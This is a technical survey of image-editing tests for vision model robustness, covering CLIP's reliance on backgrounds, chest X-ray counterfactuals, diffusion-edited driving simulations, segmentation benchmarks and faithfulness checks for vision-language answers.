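Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested how much CLIP relies on backgrounds without generating any images. They downloaded 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings. They removed unclear pictures, labelled the remaining backgrounds by hand, and ran a version of CLIP on the photographs. They kept the animals for which CLIP's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds, and called the background with the highest accuracy "easy" and the one with the lowest "hard". The resulting dataset,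 CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animals.

The CLIP model recognised 97.62 per cent of polar bears on snow and 70.91 per cent on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.76 per cent against the sky to 41.84 per cent in trees. Across all classes, the model's accuracy fell by 30.2 points. Models with the same architecture but different training data lost 22 to 24 points, and the best CLIP models lost about 9. Some of the first model's larger drop therefore arose because it was used to choose the photographs.

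ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy than CLIP models that had performed similarly on the easy photographs. This comparison favours the ImageNet classifiers, because it uses photographs on which a CLIP model failed. ImageNet-E doesn't have that bias, and CLIP still lost more. After subtracting the control, random backgrounds lowered CLIP's accuracy by 15.2 points and ResNet-50's by 11.4. However, ImageNet-E is built from ImageNet photographs, which also gives ImageNet classifiers an advantage. Together, the results make it unlikely that training on web images has stopped CLIP from relying on backgrounds.

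Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, dispute that backgrounds explain the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal. Their method groups the patches of an image into clusters of similar content, then hides one cluster at a time from the network and records how much the image's match with a class name falls. An error counts as background-driven if the clusters that matter most for the wrong answer lie on the background. GPT-4o then judges whether the remaining errors come from confusing classes that look alike, such as jaguar and cheetah.

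By this count, backgrounds drove only 6.23 per cent of a CLIP model's errors on the easy photographs and 7.26 per cent on the hard ones. The error rate rose from 32.1 to 46.6 per cent, so background-driven errors explain about 1.4 of the 14.5 additional percentage points. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, and the two groups of photographs differ in other ways, such as the flamingos' poses.

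Agarwal and colleagues' results on their own edited images suggest that the method undercounts the effect of backgrounds. They built a new benchmark, COVAR, by taking 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and using the editing model Emu2 to place each object on 20 backgrounds. The same CLIP model lost 23.78 points on average, though some classes lost more than 50 points and others almost nothing. The 2026 supplement to Agarwal's *Concept Regions Matter* reports that people rated the edits 4.86 out of 5 for how well they preserved the object.

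The new backgrounds probably caused most of the additional errors, apart from any caused by the generator's artifacts, because little else had changed. Yet the method classed only 15.6 per cent of the errors as background-driven. These errors occurred on about 7.5 per cent of the images, which accounts for less than a third of the drop in accuracy.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a property of these models that could explain the difference. The vector that such a model computes for a picture is roughly the sum of a vector for the object and one for the background, $v_o + v_b$. CLIP compares this sum with a text vector $t_k$ for each class $k$. Ignoring the scaling of vector lengths, a picture of class $y$ gets the wrong label $k$ when

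$$(t_k - t_y)\cdot v_b \;>\; (t_y - t_k)\cdot v_o.$$

The right-hand side is how much the object favors the correct class over the wrong one. This margin is small for a jaguar that looks like a cheetah, so a small contribution from the background can change the network's answer. A heat map may still show that the answer depends mostly on the animal. An error that confuses two similar animals can therefore still be caused by the background.

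### Newer vision-language models

ImageNet-E, LANCE and *Dataset Interfaces* all date from 2023, so their results are for models of that time. Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 versions of CLIP and SigLIP, a related family of image and text encoders. They also applied further changes to the background-edited pictures, for 396,000 images in total. The table gives accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | New background (%) | Also upside down (%) | Also new viewpoint (%) | Also new scale (%) |
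|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9 | 26.8 | 21.8 | 22.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5 | 46.9 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG, LAION-2B | 61.6 | 45.7 | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| SigLIP 2, SO size | 63.3 | 53.0 | 34.1 | 36.9 |
| CLIP ViT-H, DFN-5B, 378 pixels | 65.2 | 55.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |

Newer and larger models do better, but they are still sensitive to small objects. Agarwal and colleagues call scale the hardest change, but in their figures 12 of the 18 models are less accurate under new viewpoints than under changes in scale. For most models, changing the scale roughly doubles the share of errors driven by the background, while new viewpoints raise it only slightly.

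Part of the reason may be that small objects give the network few pixels to work with. An animal that covers 5 per cent of a 224-by-224 picture has about 2,500 pixels. That is enough to fill about ten 16-pixel patches, but only two or three of the 32-pixel patches that the coarsest models use. With the same training data, the share of background-driven errors under new scales was 50.7 per cent with 32-pixel patches and 30.5 per cent with 16-pixel ones. Higher resolution did not always help. Raising it from 384 to 512 pixels left one SigLIP 2 model slightly worse on new scales.

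The training method also affects how well a model handles changed backgrounds. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compared encoders with the same architecture and training data but different training methods. They scored about equally well on ordinary classification. All of them lost accuracy on ImageNet-9's swapped backgrounds, but the encoder trained with the paper's new method lost the least.

Making a corruption stronger can have little effect on a recent model's accuracy. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) tested a multimodal model on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, with three levels each of blur, noise, compression and exposure. From the mildest level to the strongest, accuracy fell by 4 points for blur and 1 for noise, and rose by almost 4 for overexposure. Stronger overexposure is unlikely to have made the questions easier, so differences of this size may be due to chance or to different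 questions at each level. These figures compare levels of corruption with each other, so they don't show that corruptions are harmless.

A model that answers in words can also fail when its image encoder has captured the information it needs. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained simple classifiers on the internal features of LLaVA-NeXT, an open model. A classifier using the encoder's output identified the right dog breed in 90.4 per cent of pictures, but the model's written answers were right for only 31.0 per cent. Increasing the language model from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised the accuracy of the written answers to 49.4 per cent and barely changed the classifier's accuracy. Chandhok and colleagues suggest that the training data are the cause, since only 0.17 per cent of the examples used to connect the encoder to the language model concerned dog breeds.

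A wrong answer about an edited picture may come from the encoder or from the way the model turns the encoder's features into words. A tester with access to those features can train a classifier on them and run it on both the source and the edited picture. If the classifier recognises the object in both, the failure lies in how the model turns features into words. Hosted models don't give this access, so testers can't assume that the results for CLIP and SigLIP hold for commercial assistants. Gemma-4's large drops in the Goldilocks study show that a recent open model also fails on changed scenes, but those images were chosen for difficulty.

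The findings on backgrounds and small objects also hold for encoders from 2025 and 2026. Narrower findings, such as the dependence on huskies, apply only to the networks tested.

### Which failures each test can diagnose

| Test | What it can diagnose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel corruptions | Sensitivity to noise, blur, compression and contrast | Whether the model relies on the object or its surroundings |
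| Edits with a mask | Reliance on the background, and weakness on small, shifted or tilted objects | Effects of light or snow on the object itself |
| Caption or instruction edits | Unexpected dependences, such as on a dog's breed | Whether an unrequested change caused the failure |
| Images from learned class tokens | Which of many conditions lower accuracy, and which improve as models improve | Whether a particular photograph would fail |
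| Graded series | How strong a change must be before a model fails | How often the model fails in real weather |
| Real photographs grouped by condition | Whether a weakness appears outside generated images | Which difference between the groups caused it |

Comparing results across tests can narrow down why a network fails. Suppose a network fails on real snowy photographs but handles generated snow well. If it also does badly under noise and blur, poor image quality is the more likely cause, and better cameras or training on corrupted images may help. If it handles noise and blur well but fails when a mask edit moves the object from a lawn to a snowfield, it probably relies on the background, and the training photographs should show the object in more places. If it passes all these tests, the generated snow may be too mild, or the real photographs may differ in some way that nobody has varied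 yet.

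## Tests in medical imaging, driving, segmentation and visual question answering

An image classifier gives one label per picture, so a tester mainly has to check that an edit hasn't changed that label. Other vision systems return an outline, a class for every pixel, a series of steering commands or a sentence. What an edit must leave alone then depends on the task:

| Task | Correct output | What the tester changes | Effect on the correct output |
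|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing an X-ray | Disease present or absent | The disease, while tubes and hospital markings stay | Changes from present to absent |
| Outlining the lungs | The border of each lung | Fluid or a device that covers part of the lungs | None, if the borders don't move |
| Driving | Steering and braking throughout a run | Scenery, season or time of day | None, if the road, the traffic and the grip stay the same |
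| Segmenting a photograph | A class for every pixel | Colour, material, weather or style | None, if the shapes stay the same |
| Segmenting a photograph | A class for every pixel | An object's size or position | The labels move with the object |
| Answering a question | An answer, perhaps with an explanation | A detail that matters to the question | Depends on the evidence that remains |

Removing a disease from an X-ray changes the correct diagnosis, so it is not a semantic perturbation. It changes the label while holding the nuisance attributes fixed, the reverse of the usual test. A classifier that relies on the nuisance attributes will still predict the disease.

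### Chest X-rays

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, edited chest X-rays to simulate three ways in which a clinic's pictures can differ from a model's training data:

- Acquisition shift: the pictures come from different scanners or follow different procedures.
- Manifestation shift: the disease appears with different accompanying features, for example without the tube that doctors use to treat it.
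- Population shift: the patients' anatomy looks different for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, for example because more of them have pacemakers.

Their generator, a latent diffusion model trained on 487,680 chest X-rays, had learned which features tend to occur together. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and part of the lung collapses. Doctors often insert a chest drain to let the air out, so most training images with a drain also show a pneumothorax. When the researchers edited the whole image with a prompt, as LANCE does, asking for a healthy lung also removed the drain.

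RadEdit prevents this with two masks. The edit mask $m_{\text{edit}}$ marks where the requested change should happen, and the keep mask $m_{\text{keep}}$ marks what must not change. The program works as follows:

1. Add fresh noise to the X-ray separately for every step $t$, which gives a series of noisy versions $\hat{x}_t$. For each step, compute the noise $z_t$ that would take the sampler exactly from $\hat{x}_t$ to $\hat{x}_{t-1}$.
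2. Start from the noisiest version. At each step, predict the noise once with the prompt, such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process", and once without it. Combine the two predictions with a guidance scale of 15.
3. Use the guided prediction $\epsilon^{g}$ inside the edit mask and the prediction without a prompt, $\epsilon^{\varnothing}$, everywhere else:

$$\epsilon_t = m_{\text{edit}} \odot \epsilon^{g} + (1 - m_{\text{edit}}) \odot \epsilon^{\varnothing}$$

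4. Take a denoising step with this prediction and add the stored noise $z_t$.
5. Inside the keep mask, replace the result with the stored version of the original:

$$x_{t-1} \leftarrow x_{t-1} + m_{\text{keep}} \odot (\hat{x}_{t-1} - x_{t-1})$$

Where the masks overlap, the keep mask takes precedence because step 5 comes last. Areas outside both masks can change slightly, which lets the generator blend the edit into its surroundings. With a single mask, Pérez-García and colleagues often got visible edges along its border.

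For the acquisition test, the researchers trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. It scored 99.1 per cent on real X-rays from both collections. They then removed the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 positive X-rays but kept traces of the source, such as the letters that mark left and right. The classifier was right on only 5.5 per cent of the edited X-rays, so it had mostly learned to recognise the collection.

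Incomplete edits could produce the same result, since a positive diagnosis is correct if the X-ray still shows the disease. As a check, the researchers trained a second classifier on positive and negative X-rays from the same collection. It scored 74.4 per cent on the real X-rays and 76.0 per cent on the edited ones. Even if the disease were still visible in all of the remaining 24 per cent of edited X-rays, the first classifier would be wrong on at least 70 per cent of the edited set. A tester could also run the first classifier on the real negative X-rays from that collection, which need no editing.

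The manifestation test used a dataset in which only 1 per cent of the images show a chest drain without a pneumothorax. The real test set had 16 such cases, and editing produced 628. One classifier's accuracy was 93.3 per cent on the real test set and 17.9 per cent on the edited images. A second classifier, which had also learned to outline the pneumothorax and the drain, scored 93.7 and 81.7 per cent. At an accuracy of about 18 per cent, using 628 cases instead of 16 reduces the standard error from roughly 10 percentage points to 1.5.

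The correct answer for every edited image is "no disease", so a classifier that never reports disease would score 100 per cent. The result therefore has to be read alongside accuracy on patients who have the disease.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy can't reveal a shortcut when the test set has the same bias as the training set. Editing the suspected variable avoids this problem, though the method needs strong assumptions. When the study also used edited X-rays for training, its measure of reliance on the shortcut fell from 0.593 to 0.115 under the strongest bias.

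Cooke and Jung (2025), in *RoentMod*, added a chosen disease to an X-ray and kept the rest of the anatomy. They measured classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than one without it. Training on the edited images raised AUC by 3 to 19 per cent on data from the same source and, for five of six diseases, by 1 to 11 per cent on outside data.

**Outlining the lungs.** For the population test, Pérez-García and colleagues added abnormalities to healthy lungs and asked segmentation networks to outline them. The lung borders should stay where they were, so the original outlines still serve as labels. The Dice score measures how well a predicted region $A$ matches the true region $B$:

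$$\frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

One network was trained mostly on healthy patients and the other on patients with various abnormalities. Their Dice scores on the original X-rays were 97.4 and 95.5 per cent, respectively. The table gives the drops in percentage points after editing.

| Added abnormality | Trained on mostly healthy lungs | Trained on varied lungs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
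| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Pacemaker | 12.4 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Filled air spaces (consolidation) | 11.5 | 7.4 | 4.1 |

If an edit shifts the lung border or leaves artifacts, both networks lose accuracy for a reason unrelated to the abnormality. The last column removes that loss if it affects both networks equally, and is the safer estimate of how much the narrow training data reduced accuracy.

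The results depend heavily on the editor. When the researchers added fluid by editing the whole picture with a prompt, as LANCE does, the more robust network's Dice score fell from 95.5 to 80.1 per cent. With RadEdit, the score was 93.9 per cent. Some of that gap may come from heavier fluid, but the unmasked edits also visibly changed the shape and position of the lungs. Automatic masking also worked poorly. DiffEdit, which predicts its own mask from the prompts, reached a Dice score of only 18.4 per cent for the pneumothorax and often included the drain.

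RadEdit can't test how a lung segmenter handles an enlarged heart, because a larger heart covers more of the lungs, so the original lung outline would be wrong. Such a test would need updated labels as well as an edited image.

### Driving in a simulator

A driving system turns camera frames into steering commands, and each command affects what the camera sees next. DeepRoad, a GAN-based forerunner from 2018, left out this feedback. It turned sunny road scenes into foggy or snowy ones and tested driving networks on separate frames. If a network steers slightly wrong in such a test, the error doesn't affect the next frame. In a moving car, the next frame would be taken closer to the edge of the lane, and small errors could add up until the car left the road.

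Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, put the image editor inside a running simulator. The simulator draws the camera's view, the editor changes the scenery, and the driving system steers from the edited frame. The simulator then moves the car according to its own physics and draws the next view. They tested four lane-keeping networks with three methods of editing:

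- Instruction: InstructPix2Pix follows a command such as "change season to autumn".
- Inpainting: Stable Diffusion redraws everything except the road. The simulator supplies an exact road mask.
- Inpainting with refinement: a second pass redraws the whole frame, guided by the edges in the original.

Diffusion models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per frame. They may also generate different trees in each frame, so the scenery would keep changing as the car moved. Baresi and colleagues therefore used the diffusion models' output to train a GAN called CycleGAN, with a separate network for each method and condition. CycleGAN took 12.3 milliseconds per frame and kept the scenery more consistent. A run of 2,000 steps took 15.7 minutes without editing, 16.0 minutes with CycleGAN and 53 to 77 minutes with the diffusion models. The 2 per cent increase with CycleGAN excludes training, which took about four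 GPU hours per network.

An edited frame is useless if the road now bends the other way, so a semantic validator checks whether the road has kept its shape. A segmentation network marks the road pixels in the original and edited frames, and a score from 0 to 1 measures how closely the two shapes match. The validator accepts frames that score 0.9 or above. It rejected 48 per cent of the frames from instruction editing, 12 per cent from refinement and under 1 per cent from plain inpainting, which leaves the road untouched.

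People compared 108 pairs of frames and reached a two-thirds majority on 87:

| | Same road, according to people | Different road |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Validator rejected | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report that 3 per cent of the images were wrongly accepted and 18 per cent wrongly rejected, as shares of all 87 pairs. Someone running the test needs to know what share of the accepted frames are bad, which is 3 out of 51, or 6 per cent. With so few frames, the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 16 per cent. Of the 36 rejections, 16 were mistakes. These mistakes waste time and, as with other filters, may make the test easier.

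Across 108 runs, the cars left the lane or hit something 600 times. The table adds up the published counts for the four driving networks, and each cell before the total covers 12 runs.

| Editing method | Familiar conditions (sunny, summer, afternoon) | Intermediate (autumn, desert, winter) | Unfamiliar (dust storm, forest, night) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
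| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

Instruction editing produced more than two thirds of the failures, and people rated its images as the least realistic. A network that has learned to drive in similar scenes should be able to handle a sunny afternoon, so the failures in familiar conditions give a rough idea of how many the editor itself causes. A better control would train a fast network to reproduce the simulator's original frames and count the driving failures on those reproductions.

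The simulator's own weather and lighting settings led to 31 failures, and Baresi and colleagues describe the result for their edited scenes as 20 times more. That ratio compares total failures, and the two totals may come from different numbers of runs. If the baseline had 16 runs, for example, it would have about 1.9 failures per run against 5.6 for the edited scenes, a ratio of about 3. The run is also the right unit for a confidence interval, because frames within a run depend on one another and frames from two runs no longer match once the steering differs.

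The researchers then tested the method on InterFuser, which drives through simulated city streets using three cameras and a laser scanner. They used the same fast network for all three views so that the scenery would match. InterFuser ran no red lights and hit no vehicles in the original scenes. In the edited scenes, it ran 25 red lights and had 3 collisions, and the run took 20 per cent longer. For this test, the validator also compared the shapes of traffic lights, signs, vehicles and pedestrians. This comparison can confirm that a traffic light is still there but not that it is still red, so someone should look at the frames before each of the 25 violations.

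Baresi and colleagues left out rain and snow because a slippery road calls for different driving, and editing the image doesn't make the simulated road slippery. They kept "winter", which raises the same problem if the image editor adds snow to the road. Snow might change how a car should drive past a street sign, even though a classifier should still give the sign the same label.

### Segmentation with reused and moved labels

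Labelling every pixel of a photograph by hand is slow, so Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) designed their edits to preserve the existing labels in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*. To change an object's colour or material, the generator must change its surface without moving its outline. The generator starts from an inversion of the photograph and reuses internal features from the reconstruction. It also uses ControlNet, an add-on that makes a generator follow a given layout, with the label map as the layout.

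The edit also has to stay on the object. With $A_n(p)$ for the cross-attention weight of word $n$ at pixel $p$ and $M$ for the object's mask, the program adjusts the noisy image to reduce

$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M} \frac{A_{\text{edit}}(p)}{\sum_n A_n(p)}\Big)^2.$$

This reaches zero when the edited word, such as "wooden", gets all the attention inside the mask. As in ImageNet-E, the program also restores everything outside the mask at every step.

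To shrink or move an object, the program scales and shifts its pixels much as ImageNet-E does, and transforms the label map in the same way so that the labels still match. The generator fills only the part of the old outline that the object no longer covers. Yin and colleagues then score only the object, so they don't have to label the new background.

The two benchmarks built this way are Pascal-EA, with about 800 images for each kind of change, and COCO-EA, with about 3,000. To control for the effect of regeneration, every photograph was also reconstructed without an edit. Reconstruction alone lowered the mean intersection over union, averaged over 13 models, by 1.2 points on Pascal-EA and 0.7 on COCO-EA. The drops below are measured relative to the scores on these reconstructions.

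| Change | Average drop on Pascal-EA (points) | Average drop on COCO-EA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Material | 23.2 | 4.7 |
| Weather | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Style | 7.0 | 8.3 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that all models are most vulnerable to changes in material, but on COCO-EA changes in weather and style both did more harm. Some of the material edits make the label doubtful. The instructions for the language model that writes the prompts give "a wooden cat sculpture" as an example, and a network may be right not to label a sculpture as a cat.

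They ranked the models by dividing each model's average score on the changed images by its score on the comparison images. The table gives this ratio as a percentage.

| Model | Type | Appearance, Pascal-EA | Appearance, COCO-EA | Size and position, Pascal-EA | Size and position, COCO-EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATSeg | Open-vocabulary | 94 | 91 | 97 | 90 |
| OVSeg | Open-vocabulary | 93 | 92 | 99 | 91 |
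| ODISE | Open-vocabulary | 92 | 89 | 95 | 92 |
| SEEM | Open-vocabulary | 92 | 90 | 97 | 90 |
| Segmenter | Transformer | 91 | 91 | 97 | 92 |
| X-Decoder | Open-vocabulary | 90 | 90 | 96 | 90 |
| Mask2Former | Transformer | 89 | 85 | 94 | 91 |
| MaskFormer | Transformer | 88 | 87 | 98 | 90 |
| SegFormer | Transformer | 87 | 87 | 97 | 90 |
| OCRNet | Convolutional | 86 | 82 | 97 | 89 |
| DeepLab | Convolutional | 84 | 85 | 95 | 94 |
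| PSPNet | Convolutional | 82 | 84 | 95 | 93 |
| GCNet | Convolutional | 81 | 80 | 95 | 92 |

Open-vocabulary models, which accept any class name as text, were the most robust to changes of appearance, but not to changes of size and position. DeepLab ranks first in the last column, but its actual score there was lower than SEEM's both before and after the change, falling from 22.1 to 20.6 while SEEM's fell from 27.4 to 24.7. A ratio can make a weak model look robust because a low score has less room to fall.

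Scores fell sharply with stronger reductions in size. OVSeg scored 78.4 on Pascal-EA at size level 0.4, 40.3 at 0.6 and 20.9 at 0.8. The other models tested at these levels also lost about half their score between 0.4 and 0.6, so the images or the scoring may be partly responsible for the drop.

Training on altered images had mixed effects. CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another, raised the ratio of Mask2Former's score on edited images to its score on unedited ones from 94 to 98 per cent for changes in size and position. AugMix lowered the ratio for changes in appearance from 89 to 84 per cent, although Mask2Former's scores under changed weather and style rose. The ratio fell because AugMix raised the score on unedited images more and made images with edited materials harder to segment.

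The main risk in this benchmark is its filter for bad pixels. A surrogate network, UperNet, computes a loss for each pixel, and the filter drops pixels whose loss is more than twice or less than half the average for their class on real photographs. If that average is 0.2, the filter keeps only pixels with a loss between 0.1 and 0.4, where the surrogate gives the correct class a probability between 67 and 90 per cent. It therefore removes every pixel that the surrogate gets wrong and most of the easy ones. The filtered areas that Yin and colleagues show are mostly object borders and failed edits, so their program may be more selective than the formula implies. Reporting the scores with and without the filter would show how many real failures it removes.

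### Questions about pictures

Editing an image can change the correct answer to a question about it. The Goldilocks study limited this problem by using only questions whose answer is an object that a detector can find. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) let the correct answer change and check whether the model responds sensibly.

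In one visual question answering test, a vision-language model answers a question about a picture and then explains its answer. A language model picks out the visual details mentioned in the explanation, and an image editor changes them. In one example, the vision-language model identifies a sport as rugby because the ball is oval, and the editor replaces the ball with a round football. When asked again, the model still answers "rugby" and describes the ball as oval.

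A model's answer can still be correct if it stays the same after an edit. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, then after the headlights are removed, the tyres and windscreen are still enough evidence for "car". The new explanation can mention that the headlights are gone, but it must not still cite them as evidence.

**Checking where the picture changed.** The test only works if the editor leaves the rest of the scene alone. The program checks this as follows:

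1. A language model reads the editing instruction and names the target object and the type of edit.
2. A detector finds the object. It looks in the edited picture if the instruction adds something, and in the original otherwise.
3. A segmentation model outlines the object, and the program widens the outline slightly to get a mask $M$.
4. The program aligns the two pictures, so that a slight shift of the whole image doesn't count as a change.
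5. It sets $\Delta(p) = 1$ for each pixel $p$ whose colour and edges, or whose local structure, differ by more than a threshold, and $\Delta(p) = 0$ for the others.
6. It computes the share of changed pixels inside and outside the mask:

$$r_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M}\Delta(p), \qquad r_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{|\overline{M}|}\sum_{p \notin M}\Delta(p)$$

7. It accepts the edit if $r_{\text{in}}$ is above 10 per cent and $r_{\text{out}}$ is below 30 per cent.

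If an edit fails, the editor gets one more attempt, which rescues about 20 per cent of the failures.

These limits are loose. In a picture of a million pixels where the object covers a tenth, an edit can pass with 10,001 changed pixels on the object and almost 270,000 elsewhere. The check also measures only where pixels changed, so it would accept an edit that changed an oval ball's colour but not its shape. Two people reviewed 128 edits, and the automatic check agreed with them in 90 and 95 per cent of cases, so the editors evidently make better edits than the limits require. A tester with a less reliable editor should tighten the limits.

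A language model scores the new answer and the new explanation separately, giving each 1 if it fits the edited picture and 0 if it doesn't. The consistency score is the product of the two. The benchmark has 300 picture-question pairs about everyday scenes, driving and 3D spatial relations. The first two columns of results are for the first edit, and the others average over up to two successive edits.

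| Model | Consistent answer (%) | Consistent explanation (%) | Both (%) | Both, spatial questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 | 61 | 60 | 43 |
| GLM-4.6V | 67 | 62 | 57 | 38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62 | 55 | 51 | 31 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 65 | 51 | 47 | 24 |
| Pixtral-12B | 58 | 50 | 47 | 35 |
| Gemma3-27B | 62 | 46 | 44 | 22 |

All six models often cited evidence that was no longer in the picture. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't describe current assistants. The ranking is also uncertain, because replacing the language model that extracts the details and judges the answers lowered Gemini's score by 6 to 8 points, as much as the gap between several neighbouring models. The edits also differ between models because they depend on each model's explanations, so a model that cites small details may get harder tests than one that cites the main object.

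Ding and colleagues also had two people score the responses. The two scorers agreed on 88 of 100, and the automatic score matched their shared verdict on 83 of those 88. A failure shows that the model's response doesn't fit the edited picture, but not whether the model missed the change or detected it but didn't account for it.

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, use image edits to find out which parts of a model process visual information. They selected 12,647 yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes such as colour, and relations such as one thing being beside another. GPT-4o proposed a replacement, such as green for red, a segmentation model outlined the relevant region, and an inpainting model redrew it. The researchers inspected the edits and discarded about 10 per cent, which had failed or changed something else.

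Wang and colleagues kept only cases where the model answered correctly on the original picture and differently on the edited one. If the edit turns a red car green, a model that changes its answer to "Is the car red?" from "yes" to "no" is correct, although they describe the switch as a failure. The selected cases therefore show that the edit affected the model, but they can't establish a failure rate.

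To locate the effect, they run the model on both pictures and copy the internal values of one layer from the original run into the edited run. If $\ell$ is the model's score for the original answer on the edited picture and $\hat\ell$ is the score after copying, the layer's effect is

$$\hat\ell - \ell.$$

A large positive value means the layer carries information about the edited detail. In the two models tested, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, the first few layers mainly processed the picture, and the middle layers connected it with the question. Information about objects reached the question's words earlier than information about attributes or relations.

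The researchers also identified attention heads, small units within a layer, that helped or hindered correct answers. Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones raised LLaVA's accuracy from 84.7 to 89.5 per cent on the questions used to find them. On POPE, a separate benchmark about which objects are present in an image, accuracy rose by only 1 to 2 points.
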